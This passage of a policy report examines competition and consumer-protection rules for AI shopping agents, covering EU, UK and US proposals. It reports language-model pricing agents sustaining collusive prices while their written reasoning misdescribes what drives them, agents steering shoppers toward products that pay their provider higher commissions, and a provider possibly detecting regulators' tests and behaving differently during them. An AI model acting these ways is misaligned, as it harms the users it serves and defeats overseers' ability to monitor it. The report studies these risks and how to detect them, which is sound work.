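The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, similarly recommends making full use of existing rules before writing new ones. Companies and others it consulted warned of algorithmic collusion, and it thinks the risk could become real in agentic commerce if agents take part in price negotiations. A study it published with its German counterpart in 2019 found existing rules adequate for the cases seen until then, but in most of those cases people had made the agreement and used software to carry it out.

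### How to catch it

Unlike older pricing programs, language models write out reasoning that investigators could read. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether reading this reasoning would expose collusion. They ran nine models in markets with two or three sellers and compared the causes each model gave for its prices with the causes that statistical tests found in the price data.

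With three sellers, GPT-5's account of which competitors it was watching matched its behaviour more closely than any other model's did, but it still charged more than the competitive price. The most collusive model wrote openly about its intention to cooperate but gave a poor account of what drove its prices. Someone reading the models' reasoning might therefore have caught that model but cleared GPT-5.

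Searching for suspicious words would be even less reliable. In a study by Fish and colleagues, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans mentioned a price war, about one in 370. It is also legal for a shopkeeper to want to avoid a price war.

Testing what agents do is more promising. An investigator with access to a company's pricing agent could run it in a simulated market, cut a competitor's price and see whether the agent retaliates and then returns to the high price. Calvano and colleagues used this test. The investigator would have to use the agent as the company set it up, because Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model can price high in one arrangement and competitively in another. The test could also miss some collusion. Once prices had settled in Lee's markets, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five, so prices stayed high with little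 of the punishment the test is meant to detect.

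## What oversight has been proposed, and would it work?

Testing a company's agent in a simulated market could expose steering as well as collusion. Regulators, think tanks and legislators have proposed this among several remedies for AI agents. Some would make agents easier to replace, so that providers lose users they treat badly, while others would restrict what providers may do to the users who stay.

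### What regulators and institutes recommend

The Autorité de la concurrence made six recommendations in Opinion 26-A-05 of July 2026. The opinion is advisory and accuses no company of breaking the law, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*.

| | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Enforce existing rules fully. If an innovation needs something more, try guidance and other soft law first, and make any new rules at EU level |
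| 2 | Use competition law to watch large companies' investments in rival agent developers, whether people can really choose an agent other than the built-in one, and how agents select and rank what they recommend |
| 3 | Keep distribution open, including the cloud marketplaces where developers rent AI models, and consider bringing those marketplaces under the EU's Digital Markets Act |
| 4 | Help people compare agents, through public education, enforcement of consumer law, technical analysis of agents and closer work between authorities |
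| 5 | Let outside agents work with large companies' services, and let users move their data from one agent to another |
| 6 | Develop the standards for agentic commerce openly, so that no dominant company controls them |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes a similar approach in *Agentic AI and consumers*. It applies existing consumer law whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, and it opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation". It also wants people to be able to share their data easily, prove their identity securely and use agents built on open standards. Davey and Derkacz note in *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance* that the CMA's guidance has no statutory force but clearly indicates how it will enforce the law.

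Two think tanks propose further oversight. Busch, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), wants the EU to settle when an agent's contracts are valid and then build consumer protection into the protocols agents use. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series that includes Busch's paper. The Open Markets Institute proposes fiduciary duties for AI agents that do the work of human agents, strong protection against surveillance, and transparency and auditing. It also wants support for competition and interoperability, and action against dominant companies that use their infrastructure or distribution to shut out rivals.

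### How the Digital Markets Act could reach agents

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to companies that the European Commission has formally designated as gatekeepers. A company broadly qualifies if one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and the company has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

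The European Commission's *DMA Review* says the DMA already covers AI features that are an integral part of a designated service. A separate agent has duties only if the Commission designates it, most likely as a "virtual assistant". The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls devices, which describes a shopping agent well. But as of April 2026 the Commission had designated neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so two of the three leading agent providers had no duties under the DMA.

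The EU's first review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) concluded that the law was fit for purpose and needed no revision. The Commission did not add generative AI to the list of services the law covers, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes, but it will assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that rules designed around entrenched platforms could soon be outdated.

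### Letting rival agents in

A built-in agent can read its user's calendar and messages more easily than a rival can. Article 6(7) of the DMA addresses this by requiring the owner of a designated operating system to give other companies the same access to the system's features as the owner's own services get. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI services on Android, and in April it set out draft measures for Google. Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank, calls the proceedings the first important test of whether the EU will use the DMA to keep one company from dominating AI services.

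*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes guaranteeing authorised AI applications permission both to read a user's data on large platforms and to act there. An agent needs both because, with read access alone, it could see that a flight to Lisbon clashed with a meeting but could not move the meeting.

EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from a network of free-market think tanks, objects that forced access weakens security. It also notes that the Commission designed its measures for today's conversational assistants and included no way to revise access rights as agents begin to act without supervision. The concern is reasonable because a rogue program that can send emails does more damage than one that can only read them. Short-lived permissions for particular tasks would reduce the risk without excluding every rival.

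Even if Article 6(7) works well and opens phones to outside agents, it does not require online shops to admit them. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was about access to a shop. Access also has to be affordable, as Meta's fees for rival chatbots on WhatsApp showed.

A start-up may also depend on a competitor for the AI model inside its agent. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes that Congress and state legislatures require model providers to be neutral among the companies that build on their models. This would help a travel start-up that rents a model from a company with its own AI travel agent. The rule would need exceptions for customers who misuse a model, and a provider could try to use those exceptions against rivals.

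### Taking an agent's memory elsewhere

Portable memory is meant to reduce lock-in. The Autorité de la concurrence wants people to be able to switch agents without losing much information or functionality, and the CMA calls portability a condition for dynamic markets.

EU law already gives people the right to move personal data they have provided from one company to another, and the DMA adds stronger duties for gatekeepers. According to the European Commission, more than 40 companies have used the DMA's portability tools to build or improve services. People can transfer their Amazon purchase history, for instance. But an agent's most useful information may be what it has inferred, such as that its user will pay $30 more to avoid a night flight. A right to data the user provided may not cover those inferences.

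Open banking in Britain suggests how long such a system takes to spread. After an investigation that ended in 2016, the CMA ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share account data with authorised companies through a common standard. The service opened in January 2018 and had about 10 million users by July 2024, six and a half years later. It made budgeting apps and direct payments from bank accounts much easier, but it didn't lead most people to leave their bank, and the largest banks still hold most current accounts.

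Open banking also provides continuing access, which a one-off export of an agent's memory does not. Continuing access to an agent's memory would let someone use two agents side by side, but it would give a dishonest agent a detailed and constantly updated profile of the user. Open banking limits this risk by admitting only authorised companies, so portable memory would probably need a similar restriction.

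### Choosing the default agent

Rules on defaults are meant to stop phone makers from choosing their customers' agents. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2025) explains that a company that owns a designated operating system must let users uninstall a built-in agent unless it is essential. If the Commission designates that agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine, the company must also show users a choice screen listing rivals.

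Choice screens for browsers and search engines have had modest results. The European Commission says alternatives such as Ecosia, Qwant and DuckDuckGo gained users after the DMA introduced the screens, and that some providers reported significant growth in France and Germany. However, a browser can double in size by growing from 1% to 2% of the market, even if the leader's share only falls from 80% to 79%.

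In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with American computer users. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. Many people had apparently avoided Bing because they had never given it a fair trial, and showing them a list of search engines does not give them that experience.

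A choice screen for agents might mainly help the market leader. ChatGPT is the name most phone owners would recognise, so the screen could weaken Google's advantage on Android and still do little for a start-up. A free trial that carried over what the user's current agent remembers about them would probably help a small provider more.

Someone also has to check that a required choice screen appears. Microsoft promised in 2009 to offer European Windows users a choice of browser, but failed to show the screen to about 15 million of them between May 2011 and July 2012. The European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013, but by then rival browsers had lost more than a year of exposure to those users.

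### Disclosing payments and ranking criteria

If an agent's provider earns $10 from one pair of headphones and $2 from another, the simplest remedy is to require the agent to tell the shopper. EU consumer law already requires online marketplaces and search services to explain the main criteria behind their rankings. Busch thinks these rules probably cover agents' recommendations, because legislators wrote them in technology-neutral terms. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidelines call for anyone who endorses a product to disclose connections that could affect the endorsement's credibility.

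Labels made little difference to what people chose in the e-book experiment, though. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that disclosure works only if consumers have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. A shopper whose agent buys without asking may never see the label.

Disclosure would be more useful if providers had to publish commissions in a form that other software could read. A second agent could then warn the shopper that the recommended product earns the provider five times the commission of a similar one, and researchers could check thousands of products for the same pattern.

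The EU may soon penalize misleading design more heavily. The Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says it would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whichever trader runs them, and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cases. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the proposal also addresses AI agents acting on people's behalf, but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users.

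### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies that develop or deploy AI agents should owe users a duty like the one a lawyer owes a client, beginning with healthcare and finance. A lawyer who recommends an expert witness in return for a secret payment breaches that duty, even if the expert is good. The companies' duty would apply only while an agent acts for a user, and only to the task the user delegated. This limit is based on a 1974 US pensions law, which imposes fiduciary duties on companies only to the extent that they perform certain functions.

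Under the duty, a provider whose agent books the traveller's week in Lisbon would have to disclose any referral fee from the hotel. It could not send her to a partner hotel if that materially undermined her interests. It would need her informed consent to use what it learned about her trip for advertising or to train its models, and it would have to ask her before taking certain high-stakes actions.

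Busch proposes "loyalty by design" and adds that protection should depend on how much the user still decides. An agent that asks before every purchase would need lighter rules than one that buys on its own. For agents that buy on their own, Busch suggests circuit breakers, such as requiring the user to confirm any purchase above a certain price. With a $500 limit, the agent that booked a $900 flight for the wrong month would have had to ask first, but the traveller would still have needed to notice the wrong date.

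A duty of loyalty is not enough, as the example of US estate agents shows. They generally owe their clients this duty, yet they seem to have steered buyers away from homes with low commissions, and clients could not see what had been left out. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI agents because each breach is invisible and usually costs one person very little, so they doubt that private lawsuits alone would work.

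A provider could remove much of the temptation by charging every seller the same fixed fee per sale. If the sellers of both pairs of headphones pay it $5, it gains nothing by recommending the worse pair. But it would still earn more from two cheap purchases than from one good one, and it might have to charge users for an agent that larger commissions had let it offer for free.

British law already covers part of this problem without a new duty. The CMA says an agent that steers or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break the law.

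### Registering and identifying agents

An agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user. A shop or bank therefore cannot tell whether the customer authorised the request, and a court may have no record of which company's agent made it.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital credentials that would show who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the agent is allowed to do. A hotel might see that a named provider's agent is allowed to book one room for a particular guest, for up to $300, within the next hour. The credential would be useless to anyone who stole it the following day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on standards for agents in February 2026. The CMA thinks Britain's digital identity scheme could support trusted agents.

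Requiring agents to identify themselves has a drawback for users if shops remain free to refuse them. Amazon, for example, could block Perplexity's Assistant more easily if the Assistant identified itself. An identification rule would therefore work better if users also had a right to send a certified agent. A registry of providers would also be hard to apply to open-source agents, which anyone can download, alter and run at home.

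### The position in the United States

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI agents. Its most direct attempt is the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner published in June 2026. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes the draft's plan for a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to operate like fiduciaries. The FTC would keep the registry, and registered providers would have to meet basic privacy and security standards.

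The draft also directs NIST to develop credentials that expire and that users can revoke. But Genasci Smith and colleagues found nothing in it that requires providers to adopt the resulting standard, and they suggest making adoption a condition of registration.

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024 it brought cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI lawyer. It has also used its power over unfair practices against manipulative website design, so it could bring a case over hidden steering by AI agents, but nobody knows yet which practices it would challenge.

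State laws mostly cover narrow uses of AI, such as deepfakes and political advertising. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI systems in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement focuses on transparency and narrower rights about automated decisions. These laws probably contain little designed for a shopper whose agent books an expensive partner hotel.

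### Testing an agent for steering

A regulator could test for steering by sending an agent matched requests and changing only the commissions. For example, it could use two pairs of headphones so similar that an unbiased agent might recommend either, which would make even a small bias detectable.

The regulator then makes 2,000 requests for noise-cancelling headphones under $150, from new accounts with no stored memory. In a random half of them, A pays the provider $10 and B pays $2. In the other half, the commissions are swapped. The regulator also shuffles the order of the products, because agents often favour the first one listed.

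An agent that ignores commissions should choose A about equally often in both halves. Suppose the tested agent chooses A 57% of the time when A pays more and 45% when A pays less. The 95% confidence interval for this 12-percentage-point difference is roughly 8 to 16, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 200 requests, the interval for the same difference would be about –2 to 26, and the regulator could not rule out chance.

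The regulator could measure the strength of the bias by changing the prices. If it has to make the better-paying pair $3 more expensive to offset its extra $8 in commission, the agent gives each dollar for its provider the same weight as 37.5 cents for the buyer. The test should include several commission sizes, because many models in the airline experiment favoured sponsors regardless of how much they paid. It should also record the agent's questions, in case it stops asking about comfort when the heavier pair carries the higher commission.

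At $1.20 per request, the estimate for a complex task in 2026, the test would cost $2,400. Repeating it for 50 pairs of products would cost $120,000, which a national regulator could afford.

Getting access is harder, because only the provider can change the commissions in the system that customers use. An outsider could compare recommendations before and after a real seller signed a partnership, but any change might be due to the seller improving its product or cutting its price at the same time.

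The Autorité de la concurrence has come closest to such a test by asking ChatGPT and Gemini shopping questions, although it did not vary any commissions. It now recommends more technical analysis of agents, including pilot projects by PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms. The DMA already requires gatekeepers to submit an audited description of how they profile consumers, but that is much narrower than an audit of what an agent recommends.

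A 12-point difference would show that commissions changed the agent's choices in the test, but it would not prove that anyone at the company intended this. It also would not show how much customers lost, because the regulator chose two products of nearly equal value. To measure harm, the regulator would have to repeat the test with a sponsored product that was clearly worse.

A test that found no difference would not clear the provider either. The agent might steer people towards certain hotels but not certain headphones, or start steering them after the next update. The provider might also detect the test, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Regulators could make that harder by using ordinary-looking accounts and checking the results against logs of real purchases.

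Customers' reports could help regulators decide what to test. Genasci Smith and colleagues want providers to report serious incidents, such as unauthorised purchases, to the FTC, with deadlines that depend on severity. This would catch a flight wrongly booked for December more reliably than an agent's choice of slightly worse headphones, which customers wouldn't know to report.

### Who writes the standards?

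A company that controls the protocol between agents and shops could favour its own agent. The French authority wants open and collaborative standard-setting to prevent this, and the CMA wants common approaches to permissions and logging. Some of this is happening voluntarily. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for example, now belongs to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects.

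Busch would also use protocols to enforce consumer law, an approach he calls "compliance by protocol". EU law requires some online shops to show a withdrawal button, but an agent that orders directly from a shop's computers bypasses the page where the button appears. A protocol could require every shop to accept a standard cancellation message. It could also carry the information shops must legally give customers, and the agent could pick out what matters to its user.

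Open governance does not guarantee good rules, partly because small shops can't afford to send engineers to every meeting as large companies do. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Anthropic released its protocol without built-in authorisation, which remains optional in later versions. Writing today's protocols into law might preserve such weaknesses or impose a standard that shops soon abandon. Busch therefore wants to wait for clearer winners before turning legal duties into technical requirements.

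### The case for restraint

Much of the conduct that worries regulators may already be illegal. Companies cannot mislead consumers or fix prices, even through an AI agent, and courts have begun to apply ordinary liability rules to chatbots. Most of those the French authority consulted wanted to keep the legal framework stable, partly because the technology may change before new rules can be written and applied. After the Commission published the Digital Fairness Act, retailers' associations similarly asked legislators to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

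The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and found that prices had declined. This is encouraging for companies that want to rent a model, but it is weaker evidence about whether their agents can reach customers.

Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. If registration, audits and legal advice cost every agent provider $2 million a year, a provider with 100 million users would pay two cents a user, while one with 100,000 would pay $20. The DMA avoids this problem by placing its duties only on gatekeepers. A registry or audit rule could similarly exempt small providers, at least until their agents handled a certain value of purchases.

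Busch accepts that early rules could misjudge the technology, but thinks the risk of acting too late is now greater. The EU's main platform laws arrived when a few companies already dominated, which made intervention difficult and expensive. Busch thinks agentic commerce has not reached that point yet.

The two risks vary by remedy. A regulator can test agents now under existing consumer law, and can withdraw mistaken guidance in a week. A requirement is much harder to undo once thousands of shops have built it into their software, and a default that hundreds of millions of people no longer think about may be even harder to undo.
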